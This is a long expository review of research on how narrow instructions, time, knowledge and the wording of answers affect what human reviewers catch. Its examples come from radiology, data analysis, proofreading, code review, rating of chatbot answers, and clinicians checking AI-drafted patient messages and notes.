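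Many of the students who missed the gorilla had never plotted the data, so it was never in front of them. A student can compare two averages or compute a correlation without a plot, and Yanai and Lercher found that students with hypotheses very often skipped it. The instruction changed what the students did as well as what they noticed. Skipping a step is not inattentional blindness, but it could matter just as much to raters. A rater who has to judge only the tone of an answer has no reason to open the source it cites or run the code it contains. Some faults show up only after a step like that, and even an alert rater won't find them by rereading the answer.

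In Yanai and Lercher's study, students with hypotheses also more often gave up early or did not attempt the exercise, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

### The dispute over the gorilla

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) object in *The data-hypothesis relationship* that nobody can explore data without a hypothesis, because even a vague hunch about what might be interesting guides the search. They compare the experiment to a magician's trick, because the experimenters hide something, distract people and then reveal what they missed. They also think the gorilla is as irrelevant to a question about health as a gorilla-shaped cloud is to a meteorologist.

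In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher reply that they set out to test distraction, and used the gorilla only to record whether students had plotted the data. They add that the shape of a cloud of data points is highly relevant to an analyst, because it can reveal clusters, outliers or groups that reverse an overall trend. They accuse their critics of stretching "hypothesis" to cover almost any thought. In *Data bias*, the critics (Felin, Koenderink and colleagues, 2021) answer that the remedy for a hypothesis that blinds people is a better hypothesis.

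Yanai and Lercher make the stronger argument about relevance. Real people's steps and weights do not form a waving gorilla, so a student who saw it would know that the data were fake and the correlations meaningless. But their critics have a point about open questions. A rater told to report "anything wrong" still has some idea of what wrong looks like, and may not look beyond it. The advice to find a better hypothesis also fits the radiology results, where naming the right abnormality worked very well, but it is less useful to a team that doesn't know which failure to name.

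Felin and colleagues also claim that people would presumably find the gorilla if asked to look for something unusual. Another experiment comes close to testing that claim.

### A dinosaur in a plot already drawn

In *Jurassic Mark*, Boger, Most and Franconeri (2021) gave people ready-made scatterplots, so nobody could miss the unexpected pattern because they hadn't drawn a plot. Each plot contained blue crosses, blue circles and green circles. People watched five series of seven plots. One group judged whether the crosses more often formed a forward slash or a backward slash, while the other only watched for "anything unusual". In the third and fifth series, the green circles in one plot formed a dinosaur. Each plot stayed on screen for one second in one version of the experiment and two and a half seconds in another.

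The table shows the results beside those of the gorilla dataset. The confidence intervals come from the same method as those for the breast tumour.

| Hidden picture | Missed with a specific task | Missed with an open instruction | Difference in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla in the dataset | 14 of 19 (74%) | 5 of 14 (36%) | 38 | 4 to 62 |
| Dinosaur, 1 second per plot | 14 of 15 (93%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 68 | 36 to 83 |
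| Dinosaur, 2.5 seconds per plot | 11 of 18 (61%) | 2 of 19 (11%) | 51 | 20 to 71 |

The dinosaur results suggest that a specific task can make people miss something even when it is on the screen, so missing plots do not fully explain the misses. At the slower speed, the true gap may be smaller than 51 points, because some people said yes too readily. Boger and colleagues also asked everyone whether they had seen a gorilla, although there was none. In the slower version, five of the 17 people with the open instruction who reported the dinosaur also reported a gorilla, as did two of the seven who reported the dinosaur after judging the crosses. If the dinosaur reports from all these people count as misses, the miss rates become 72% for those who judged the crosses and 37% for those with the open instruction, and the gap shrinks to 35 points. The same correction makes almost no difference at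 the faster speed.

The study's design limits what it implies for raters. Boger and colleagues recruited the groups separately, and they excluded six people for judging the crosses badly but had no equivalent test for the others. People with the open instruction had no other task, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a narrow task from that of a demanding one. The researchers also chose the colours and shapes to make the dinosaur easy to ignore and removed each plot within seconds, whereas a rater can look at an answer for as long as the job allows.

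As Felin and colleagues predicted, most people who were watching for something unusual reported the dinosaur. The doctors also had an open request, but they did much worse at noticing the eye examination. A dinosaur is unmistakable once someone sees it, whereas a sentence about pupils looks ordinary unless the reader asks how a body scan could have tested them.

People can also see what they expected in a plot. Yanai and Lercher (2021) showed participants an invented plot of wealth against life satisfaction, with the points coloured by age group. Overall, richer people were less satisfied, but within each age group they were more satisfied. Of the 119 participants who expected a positive relationship, 42 concluded that there was one, compared with seven of the 52 who expected a negative relationship.

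### Finding one typo and missing another

Proofreading is closer to a rater's work, because proofreaders search text for faults they know may be there. In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, people looking for errors of spelling, grammar and meaning missed 39% on average. When the errors were already marked, they failed to correct only 7%, so their main difficulty was finding the errors.

Proofreaders also seem prone to subsequent search misses. *Eye Movements Reveal Satisfaction of Search Effects in Proofreading (2019)* describes two eye-tracking experiments in which people looked for typos, one with paragraphs and one with lists of words. Some typos were easy to spot, such as "carpeb" for "carpet", and others were hard, such as "mitsake" for "mistake". People who had found an easy typo were less likely to find a hard one, and they looked at the hard one for less time and went back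 to it less often. This suggests that they missed it because they searched less thoroughly after an early success, rather than because the first typo was still taking up their memory. Gloskey (2018), in *Visual Search Array Structure and Satisfaction of Search Errors*, compared words in a line with words scattered across the screen and found that the layout made no difference.

The size of this effect depends on the calculation. The usual method takes the occasions on which people found the easy target first, works out how often they went on to find the hard one, and compares that with how often they find the hard one when it appears alone. Becker and colleagues show with a worked example why this can produce an effect from nothing. Applied to typos, suppose that people find the hard one 65% of the time and the easy one 90% of the time, and that finding one has no influence on the other.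 They will find both in 58.5% of texts (0.65 × 0.90). If they find the easy one first in four fifths of those, that makes 46.8% of all texts. In another 31.5% they find only the easy one. The usual method then gives

46.8 ÷ (46.8 + 31.5) ≈ 60%

which looks like a five-point drop from 65%. The calculation leaves out the texts in which people found the hard typo first, and those are likely to be the ones where it was easiest to see. The eye movements don't depend on this sum, so they are better evidence that people searched less carefully.

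For a rater, the equivalent would be to mark an obviously invented reference and then skim the paragraph that contains the wrong dose. In the proofreading experiments, both typos were faults that people had been told to find, so the results don't show whether finding an assigned failure also makes people miss an unassigned one. A broad instruction would not necessarily prevent such a miss, since the rater may feel that the job is done after finding one fault.

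## Programmers reviewing code with and without a security instruction

Before a change to a program goes into use, another programmer usually reads it and comments on any problems. This practice, called code review, is similar to rating chatbot answers in that the reviewer checks text that someone else wrote, can reread it, and may need special knowledge to see that a plausible line is wrong. Experiments on instructions have been better in code review than in radiology, because researchers have planted bugs in code and randomly assigned what each reviewer was told, whereas the breast tumour and dinosaur experiments compared groups recruited separately.

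### Asking for security flaws

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 developers review the same 160 lines of Java code, which handled sign-ups for a web service. The code contained two planted security flaws. When the database returned an error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

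The researchers asked one group of developers to review the code. They told the other three groups that they were interested in security issues and defined a software vulnerability. Two of those three groups also had to work through a checklist, either a general one with 22 security questions or one with seven questions chosen to fit this code.

| Instruction | Missed the password in the log | Missed MD5 |
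|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 32 of 33 (97%) | 26 of 33 (79%) |
| Look for security issues | 22 of 41 (54%) | 16 of 41 (39%) |
| Look for security issues, with 22 questions | 19 of 35 (54%) | 15 of 35 (43%) |
| Look for security issues, with 7 questions | 22 of 41 (54%) | 13 of 41 (32%) |

The security instruction alone lowered the miss rate by 43 percentage points for the password (95% confidence interval 24 to 58, by the method used for the breast tumour) and by 40 points for MD5 (17 to 57). Across both flaws, developers told to focus on security had a detection rate of 54%, about four and a half times the 12% rate of the others. Braz and colleagues write that the developers given the instruction were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio.

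Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 did not finish it. If the security instruction led more of the weaker reviewers to quit, the groups would not be comparable, but uneven dropout is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

Developers who had no security instruction most often said they missed the password flaw because they were concentrating on something else, such as the structure or readability of the code. For MD5, the most common reason was lack of knowledge, and three people said such things were not their responsibility. An instruction can redirect attention and make clear whose job something is, but it can't supply knowledge. Lack of knowledge was also the main reason given by developers who missed MD5 despite having the instruction.

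These results suggest that a broad instruction isn't enough. Of the 33 developers told only to "review the code", which covers every kind of bug, all but one missed a password written to a log in plain text. Subsequent search misses don't explain this, since only eight of the 33 found either flaw and none found both. A team that can guess the general area of a failure, but not the failure itself, may do better. An instruction that named only a category, security, worked about as well as checklists with questions that pointed towards the planted flaws.

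Some developers ignored the checklist or read it only after they had finished, though 32 of the 76 who had one found it helpful. A moderate benefit is still possible. The short checklist lowered the miss rate for MD5 by a further 7 points, but the confidence interval runs from a 27-point improvement to a 13-point worsening.

The experiment can't show whether the security instruction made programmers miss other problems in the code, because Braz and colleagues had used trial runs to remove them.

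### A comment about one kind of bug

An experiment by some of the same researchers did include a second kind of bug. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) gave each of 85 developers one of two short Java programs. Each program had three planted bugs, two of one kind and one of another. A randomly chosen half of the developers also saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. Spadini and colleagues expected the comment to help developers find the other bug of that kind and to distract them from the third bug.

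In the program where the comment drew attention to a neglected kind of fault, that fault was a null-pointer bug, which crashes a program when a value it needs is missing. Reviewers rarely check for this in values passed from elsewhere, because they assume the other code has already checked. In the other program, the comment was about a corner case, an unusual input for which the program gives the wrong answer. Reviewers normally look for corner cases.

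| Kind of bug | Missed with the comment | Missed without it | Difference in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-pointer bug, after a comment on another null-pointer bug | 8 of 21 (38%) | 15 of 17 (88%) | −50 | −69 to −19 |
| Corner case in the same program | 7 of 21 (33%) | 3 of 17 (18%) | +16 | −13 to 40 |
| Corner case, after a comment on another corner case | 12 of 22 (55%) | 17 of 25 (68%) | −13 | −38 to 14 |
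| Null-pointer bug in the same program | 9 of 22 (41%) | 9 of 25 (36%) | +5 | −21 to 31 |

The comment helped a great deal when it concerned a kind of bug that people usually neglect. It made no clear difference to anything else. Spadini and colleagues conclude that such comments act as reminders and don't distract reviewers from other bugs. They add that even with ten times as many participants, any harm would probably be trivial.

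That is too confident. A loss of 5 points may be trivial, but a loss of 16 is not, and the experiment was too small to distinguish either from zero. Across the two programs, developers who saw a comment missed the other kind of bug 37% of the time, compared with 29% for those who didn't, a difference of 9 points (confidence interval −11 to 27). A loss of that size could matter because it could apply to every kind of failure that nobody mentioned. If an instruction made people 43 points better at catching one failure and 9 points worse at catching each of ten others, they would miss more failures overall.

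The comment was also only a hint, since Spadini and colleagues asked everyone to find as many bugs as possible, leaving aside style and design. The radiologists in the experiment with the liver and kidney donors likewise had to report anything of concern. Neither experiment shows what happens when people are told to look for only one kind of failure.

### Inspectors with separate assignments

Software inspectors have worked from narrower assignments. Before anyone writes a program, inspectors search for faults in the requirements document, which sets out what the program should do. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, tested three ways of doing this with 48 graduate students in teams of three. The students searched two documents, one for a water-level monitor, with 42 known faults, and one for a car's cruise control, with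 26. The faults had arisen naturally, and the students had two hours to look for them.

In some teams, everyone looked for faults of any kind, with or without a shared checklist. In others, each member followed a different "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault. The three scenarios covered inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, and missing or ambiguous functions.

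Teams with scenarios found 51% of the faults, and the other teams found 35%. Porter and Votta replicated this result with 18 professional developers in a paper also called *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. The developers' teams found 38% of the faults with scenarios and 21% without. As in the security experiment, checklists were no better than a general request.

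Porter and colleagues also compared individual inspectors, and found that those with a scenario were better at finding the faults it covered and no worse at finding the rest. The individual comparison matters because a team's total could hide faults that one member missed and another caught. This result is the strongest evidence against the worry that a narrow assignment makes people miss everything else.

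The team results fit that finding. Porter and Votta estimate that the three scenarios covered only about half of the faults on the checklist. One student team using scenarios found 31 of the 42 faults (74%) in the water-level document. If the scenarios covered about half of those 42, the team must have found at least ten that no scenario covered.

This finding supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. First, a scenario includes a procedure for working through the document, which a narrow instruction does not. Having to trace every data item will expose other faults along the way, but an instruction to "flag rude answers" has no such side effect. Second, every inspector had a list of all the fault types, including those outside their scenario, so they knew other faults existed and what they looked like.

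The inspectors also had little to lose. An instruction can't make people miss a fault that they would have missed anyway, so

effect of narrowing ≤ 100% − miss rate under a broad instruction

In one team without scenarios, the three members individually found four, six and seven of the 26 faults in the cruise-control document, an average miss rate of 78%. For inspectors like these, a narrower instruction could add at most 22 points to the miss rate, and a study of this size could easily fail to detect an increase of 11 points. The possible increase is much larger for flagrant failures. Only 3% of radiologists missed the breast tumour when a list named it. If a broad instruction would have worked nearly as well, a narrow one could have raised the miss rate by almost 97 points.

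### Why the losses were smaller than in radiology

Inspectors and code reviewers had more time than the people who missed gorillas and dinosaurs. Inspectors had two hours for a document of 24 or 31 pages, compared with three minutes for a lung scan or a second for a plot. In the code review experiments, developers who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the password in the log, and also more likely to find the corner case that matched a comment. This doesn't prove that extra time would help everyone, because careful people may simply take longer.

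Being able to reread the text is not enough on its own. The doctors who overlooked the eye examination in a radiology report could also reread it, although they had only three minutes. Professional duty explains even less, since the radiologists had such a duty and the graduate students did not.

The location of the unassigned faults probably mattered more. Inspectors had to work through the same requirements whichever faults they were looking for, so the other faults were in text they had to read. The breast tumour was outside the area the radiologists were searching. Raters are more like the inspectors when the fault is in a sentence they have to read anyway, and more like the radiologists when it is somewhere they have no reason to look.

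The breadth of the task may matter most. Nobody mentioned other abnormalities to the radiologists who missed the tumour, whereas the developers who saw a comment still had to find every bug they could, and the inspectors had the full list of fault types. A specific focus seems to do much less harm when people know that other failures count too. This is a guess, because no experiment here varied the breadth of the task while keeping the focus, material and time the same.

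### Reviewing code written by AI

There is much less evidence on which failures people catch in AI-written code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which people programmed with an AI assistant. One participant noticed at once that the assistant's code for updating a profile accepted whatever identity the user sent, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. Another asked the assistant whether there were further security concerns and learned of one they had not considered, an attack that floods a site with traffic. The other 12 either didn't review for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

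Only one person in 14 therefore caught an unmentioned security problem without the assistant's help. Developers whom Braz and colleagues simply asked to review the code did similarly poorly. But nobody in these sessions was randomly assigned a security instruction, so the sessions can't show how many of the flaws such an instruction would have revealed. They suggest that asking an assistant an open question can widen a review, at least when the assistant has information about the problem.

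In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files. People had written all the code, but labels credited parts of it to a fictional AI tool and showed the prompt it had supposedly been given. Practitioners looked at the same passage for longer when it carried the label, up to 60% longer for more complex code, but their eye movements showed no change in how thoroughly they read.

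Twelve of the 32 said that they judged labelled code by different criteria, such as giving more weight to correct logic. Fourteen used the prompt in their review, and some of them treated it as a list of requirements to check the code against. Using the prompt this way could unintentionally narrow a review. A prompt for a sign-up form may not include anything about passwords in logs, so code can meet every requirement in the prompt and still leak them. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files but chose not to score who found them, so it is unknown whether the extra looking helped or which faults people missed.

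AI programs also write review comments, like the earlier reviewer's comment in the experiment by Spadini and colleagues. These comments might remind people of bugs they would otherwise neglect, but people can't rely on them to cover everything. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI review agents on bugs that people had already found, and the agents missed more than 20% of them.

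Reviewers at work may also have far less time than the participants in these experiments. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that had set out to double its developers' output with AI. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of its proposed code changes. The number of changes had grown 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

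The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They acknowledge that this measure can miss defects. It is especially weak for the kind of flaw that Braz and colleagues planted. A program that writes passwords to a log keeps working, so nobody has a reason to reverse the change until someone notices the leak.

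## Raters scoring chatbot answers against set criteria

People who rate chatbot answers usually have to use a form that someone else designed, so they can notice a failure and still have nowhere to report it.

### One answer on three forms

A rater might notice that the polite answer in the opening example recommends ten times the safe dose of a common painkiller.

In the simplest form, raters say which of two answers they prefer overall, or score each out of five. They are meant to consider every kind of failure, so a rater who notices the problem with the dose will presumably prefer the other answer. But the developer receives only the choice, and can't tell whether the answer lost because of the dose or because its prose was dull. If both answers recommend the same dose, the choice can't reveal the problem.

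On another form, raters score one named criterion, such as politeness. The painkiller answer deserves full marks for politeness. Unless the form has a comment box, the rater can't report the problem with the dose.

In the most detailed form, the rater highlights the faulty words in every error, picks a type from a list and often adds an explanation. The developer then learns where the dose is and what is wrong with it, if the list has a suitable type. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme called Scarecrow, which had ten types. One type covered facts that the rater knew were wrong. Another, "Needs Google", covered claims that a reader would have to look up, and the researchers told raters not to look them up. A rater who only suspected that the dose was wrong would have had to give it the same label as any unfamiliar name or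 number. The researchers left these labels out when they totalled the errors in each system's text.

Researchers may also drop error types from a list over time. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, started with ten types but removed harmful answers and two others for their second experiment because raters had rarely reported them. That makes sense if such failures are rare, but raters may also have reported few because they overlooked them. On the shorter form, a rater could still have marked the dose as a factual error or mentioned the danger in a text field for other factors.

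### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures the effect of narrowing on human raters of chatbot answers.

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested the effect of narrow and broad instructions on AI models rather than people. Each of 64 written radiology cases described a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding. When Shin asked for all clinically significant findings, four models mentioned the second finding almost every time. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in only 8 to 53% of cases, a drop of 47 to 92 percentage points.

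These figures can't stand in for human ones, because the models may have just kept to the subject. Shin replies that people miss the gorilla for the same reason, because they were told to count passes. But most viewers who missed the gorilla said they hadn't seen it even when asked directly. A rater who sees the dose but doesn't report it because the instructions mention only rudeness has a different problem, which a better form could fix.

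The nearest comparison among human raters is the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues. They collected 900 pieces of text, most of them written by AI models, and recruited crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online. One group checked each text for the ten types of error. Another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the second group's scores:

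predicted score = b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Here b is the score for a text with no marked errors, each e is 1 if the first group marked that error and 0 if it didn't, and each w is the number of points deducted for that error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most, and factual errors and misstatements of the user's material lowered it much less.

People who judge overall quality may therefore overlook false claims, or they may notice them and not mind much. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The low weight for factual errors may also be partly an artefact of unreliable marking. Raters agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 compared with 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), and unreliable marks lead to underestimates of how much an error affects judgements of overall quality.

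The overall scores from the group with the list followed the marked errors more closely. The list may have primed people to weigh the errors on it, as Hosking and colleagues conclude. But the same people gave both the marks and the scores, and someone who has just ticked "factually incorrect" will tend to give a matching score whether or not the list changed what they noticed. The list barely affected the average scores, which differed between the groups by at most 0.13 points for any source of text. The experiment also had no planted failures outside the list, so it can't show whether the list made people miss anything.

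### How many raters it takes

Raters often fail to report even the errors they were asked to find. In trial runs, Dou and colleagues found that any one rater had only a low to moderate chance of spotting a given error, so they had ten people mark up each paragraph. All ten had completed paid training and scored at least 90 out of 100 on a test. Even so, one rater typically caught 35% of the repetition, 9% of the self-contradictions and 3% of the known factual errors that the other nine had marked between them.

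A simple calculation suggests how many raters a team would need. If each rater has the same chance r of catching an error, and catches it independently of the others, then

share of errors that k raters catch = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

| Type of error | Caught by one rater | Caught by ten raters | Raters needed to catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 35% | 99% | 6 |
| Incoherence | 15% | 80% | 15 |
| Self-contradiction | 9% | 61% | 25 |
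| Known factual error | 3% | 26% | 76 |

Only the first column comes from the Scarecrow data, and the others are rough estimates. The comparison counted an error as missed if the rater highlighted different words or chose another type, so people probably noticed more than these figures suggest. But some errors are hard for everyone to spot, and extra raters help less with those than the formula implies. Two or three raters per answer might be enough to catch most repetition but could still leave most factual errors unreported.

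Later work suggests that adding raters also adds false alarms. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a check of 108 human marks from similar tasks, in which the researchers judged only 45.3% fully correct. Dou and colleagues, by contrast, thought most of the errors their raters marked were real. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people who marked errors in the same summaries made 176 and 154 marks, with little overlap. Someone has to sort through these marks before a team can use them.

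Giving each rater more time doesn't solve the problem either. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid OpenAI contractors to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then had other contractors review it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. They still caught far fewer bugs than AI models did. The researchers attributed this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge, then to the difficulty of the bugs. The reviewers had to look for problems of any kind, so a narrow instruction can't be the cause. The bugs were deliberately subtle, so the result is weak evidence about flagrant failures.

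The same researchers had an AI critic comment on a large sample of answers from ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. Most of this data had nothing to do with code. When the critic pointed out a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the comment in view, and in 24% of these cases the reviewer decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without AI comments, second raters substantially lowered the rating of only 6% of "flawless" answers.

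The 24% comes only from answers in which the critic had found a problem, and these were presumably worse than average, so it does not show that the comments quadrupled what people noticed. Some reviewers may also have believed comments about problems that did not exist, a risk McAleese and colleagues acknowledge. But the results do show that raters often accepted answers that another person, after being shown a fault, considered seriously flawed. Naming the breast tumour helped radiologists in the same way.

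The AI models in all three of these older studies are long out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so old error rates are a poor guide to how many failures raters miss now.

### Knowledge and pay

A rater who misses an unsafe dose may not know what a safe dose is. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that helps separate lack of knowledge from lack of attention. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted several kinds of error.

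People caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the reporting rules, although a summary of the rules was at the bottom of every screen. Everyone had the same instruction, so narrowing can't explain this gap. The most likely explanation is that people looked at the figure and didn't understand why it was wrong. A team therefore can't take a high miss rate for wrong doses as a sign of inattention until it has checked that its raters recognise a wrong dose when someone points to it.

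Beck and colleagues also offered a randomly chosen half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth. The offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy. This suggests that many people were already trying, though the bonus was small and most had little chance of winning it. The experiment doesn't rule out that paying per item reduces accuracy, because everyone received the same fixed fee and nobody could earn more by rushing through extra tables.

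Hosking and colleagues paid raters £0.60 to check a pair of answers for errors, and the median rater earned over £13 an hour, so the typical rater must have spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read the request and both answers, decide whether each answer contained any of seven types of error, and check doubtful facts on Wikipedia or Google. A rater working this fast may fail to look up a dose whether the instructions are narrow or broad. Low pay per item would then raise the miss rate under both, without necessarily changing the difference between them.

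### Persuasive prose

The wording of an answer can also discourage raters from checking it. In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told AI models to answer either cautiously or with authority, without telling the raters. They also checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table excludes answers in which the model refused the request.

| Style of answer | Answers in which raters reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
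|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style requested | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Even if every error raters reported was real, they caught errors in only about one in eleven of the faulty assertive answers, compared with more than half of the faulty cautious ones. These proportions are imprecise because the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style. The researchers also concede that their own judgements were not strictly unbiased. But the direction is clear enough to apply to the painkiller example, where a rater is less likely to question "take ten tablets" than "I'm not certain, but perhaps ten tablets".

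The researchers had told the raters to look for factual errors, so this was not inattentional blindness. It is another reason a clearly visible fault can go unreported, and a broad instruction would not remove it.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, found signs of the same problem with newer chatbots. Three academics rated answers from four chatbots in three rounds, each with a different form. The first form had a long list of criteria and a field for "other findings". The second replaced the names of the criteria with plain questions. On the third, raters said whether the answer contained errors or other problems. In all three rounds, the raters tended to treat length and many references as signs of quality.

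In the first round, a user wanted to see Japan's cherry blossom but could travel only in mid-May. The chatbot recommended festivals that would already be over, and mentioned only at the end that most of the blossom would be gone. Oliveira and colleagues give this as an example of misplaced information, which their raters seldom reported, although they could have done so under the relevance criterion or in the field for other findings.

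In the third round, the researchers asked about a UNESCO charter on AI education that does not exist. One chatbot correctly said so, but then listed changes in UNESCO's policy as if they answered the question. None of the three raters objected. They may have overlooked the speculation, or thought the answer good enough because it corrected the false premise.

The study can't show which form works best, because it had only three raters and the questions changed along with the forms. It does suggest that adding a box for other problems, or asking for any error, is not enough to make people report everything. The open question at the end of the gorilla dataset exercise was not enough either.

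### Seen but reported as something else

The raters in the study by Oliveira and colleagues also did not always stick to the criterion they were asked about. When asked about correctness, they sometimes judged how much detail an answer gave, and when asked about relevance, they sometimes judged its consistency or bias. One complained that an answer named only one public health problem at the 2024 Olympics, although the question had asked for only one.

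Hosking and colleagues found similar confusion when they gave raters some answers to a different question. These answers deserved low marks for relevance. But raters also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though neither depends on what the user asked and the instructions said to judge each type of error separately. The researchers suspect that people first form a general impression of an answer, which then influences all their other judgments.

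A failure that raters weren't asked to look for can therefore affect a score without anyone reporting it. A rater who is shocked by the painkiller dose, but has only a scale for rudeness, might give the answer a worse mark for rudeness. The developer would then see a polite answer with a poor score and might blame a careless rater. Teams that discard odd scores could be losing the only evidence of a serious failure. This is speculation, because neither study planted failures outside the criteria, but asking raters to explain scores that look wrong would be an easy way to test it.

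Guidelines can also discourage reports by making them more work. Beck and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions, missing more errors but raising fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was no lower. They seem to have become more reluctant to reject suggestions rather than worse at recognising errors. A rater who has to write a paragraph to report anything outside the criteria may become similarly reluctant, and a rater whose supervisor treats such comments as mistakes has even more reason to stay silent.

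Teams have some reason to keep their guidelines strict. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed much more about whether a review mentioned one particular bug than about whether the review was complete. Results also depend heavily on how a criterion is defined. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a case in which changing the criterion cut the error rate an AI judge measured in the same 100 clinical notes from 35.2% to 9.1%. Without a fixed definition, a team can't tell whether a new model is better or its raters have become more lenient. But a team can keep its definition of rudeness fixed and still give raters a separate, quick way to report a dangerous dose.

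### Whether users report what raters miss

Users may not complain about failures that get past the raters. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used an AI model to classify 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model detected some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of these failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

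That figure exaggerates how much users overlook. In most of the conversations the user sent only one message, so anyone who noticed a bad answer and left made no complaint in the conversation. When Potts and Sudhof counted only longer conversations, the share without any overt sign fell to 50%. A developer who relied on complaints would still miss many failures.

Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer a sample of the old requests. The failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%. They report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but no user saw the new answers, so nobody could have objected to them. The drop in the failure rate is more informative than the finding about invisibility, and it may make a rater's job harder because rarer failures are easier to miss.

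## Clinicians checking AI-drafted notes and messages

Some AI systems draft replies to patients' messages, and others, called AI scribes, turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note. A clinician is supposed to check the text before it goes to the patient or into the record. Clinicians have some advantages over most raters, because they know the subject, often know the patient, and are responsible for mistakes they let through.

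AI-drafted notes contain plenty of errors for clinicians to catch. *One note in three* (2026) describes an audit of 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes. A filter first removed the less important suspected errors, and two AI models then tried to refute the rest. The companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, reports that 31.3% of the notes had at least one error that survived this process. Two of the three products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. The researchers work for a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have an interest in finding errors, but it is hard to dispute that the recorded examinations were errors.

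### Errors planted in replies to patients

Joshua Biro and colleagues published the main planted-error experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each handled 18 patient messages that came with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained either a false statement or a potentially harmful omission. The researchers checked whether the doctors corrected these errors before "sending" the replies.

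On average, the doctors failed to deal with 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one dealt with all four. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and that they sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

These figures are imprecise because the study was small. A miss rate of 13 in 20 has a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 82%. The one perfect score may also have been luck. If every doctor had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, the chance that at least one of the 20 would catch all four would be about 22%.

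Both summaries describe the doctors' task as reviewing drafts, and neither mentions an instruction to look for errors or a list of error types. The doctors seem to have had only their ordinary duty to send a correct reply, which covers any kind of failure. That broad duty was not enough to make most of them fix the errors, just as "review the code" was not enough to make programmers report a password in a log. The experiment had no second group with a different instruction, so it can't measure the effect of narrowing the instruction.

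Doctors failed to deal with 66.6% of the faulty drafts and sent 35 to 45% unchanged, so they edited roughly 22 to 32% without properly fixing the error. The doctors who made these edits had read at least part of the draft closely enough to change it. Some may have noticed the error and thought it harmless.

Doctors in real clinics may let fewer errors through because they can ignore the drafts. According to records in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 healthcare professionals in New York used only 19.4% of drafts. If they mostly discarded the bad ones, errors would reach patients less often than in the simulation.

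### Noticing what is missing

An omission should be harder to notice than a false statement, because nothing on the page draws attention to it. A reader can see a wrong dose and question it, but to notice a missing allergy, they have to think of allergies unprompted, find out what the patient said, and check that the note doesn't mention it anywhere. Radiologists who overlook a missing collarbone face a similar problem. Overlooking an omission isn't strictly inattentional blindness, since the missing item isn't there to be seen. The closest thing to a visible target is the sentence in the transcript or record that should have made it into the note.

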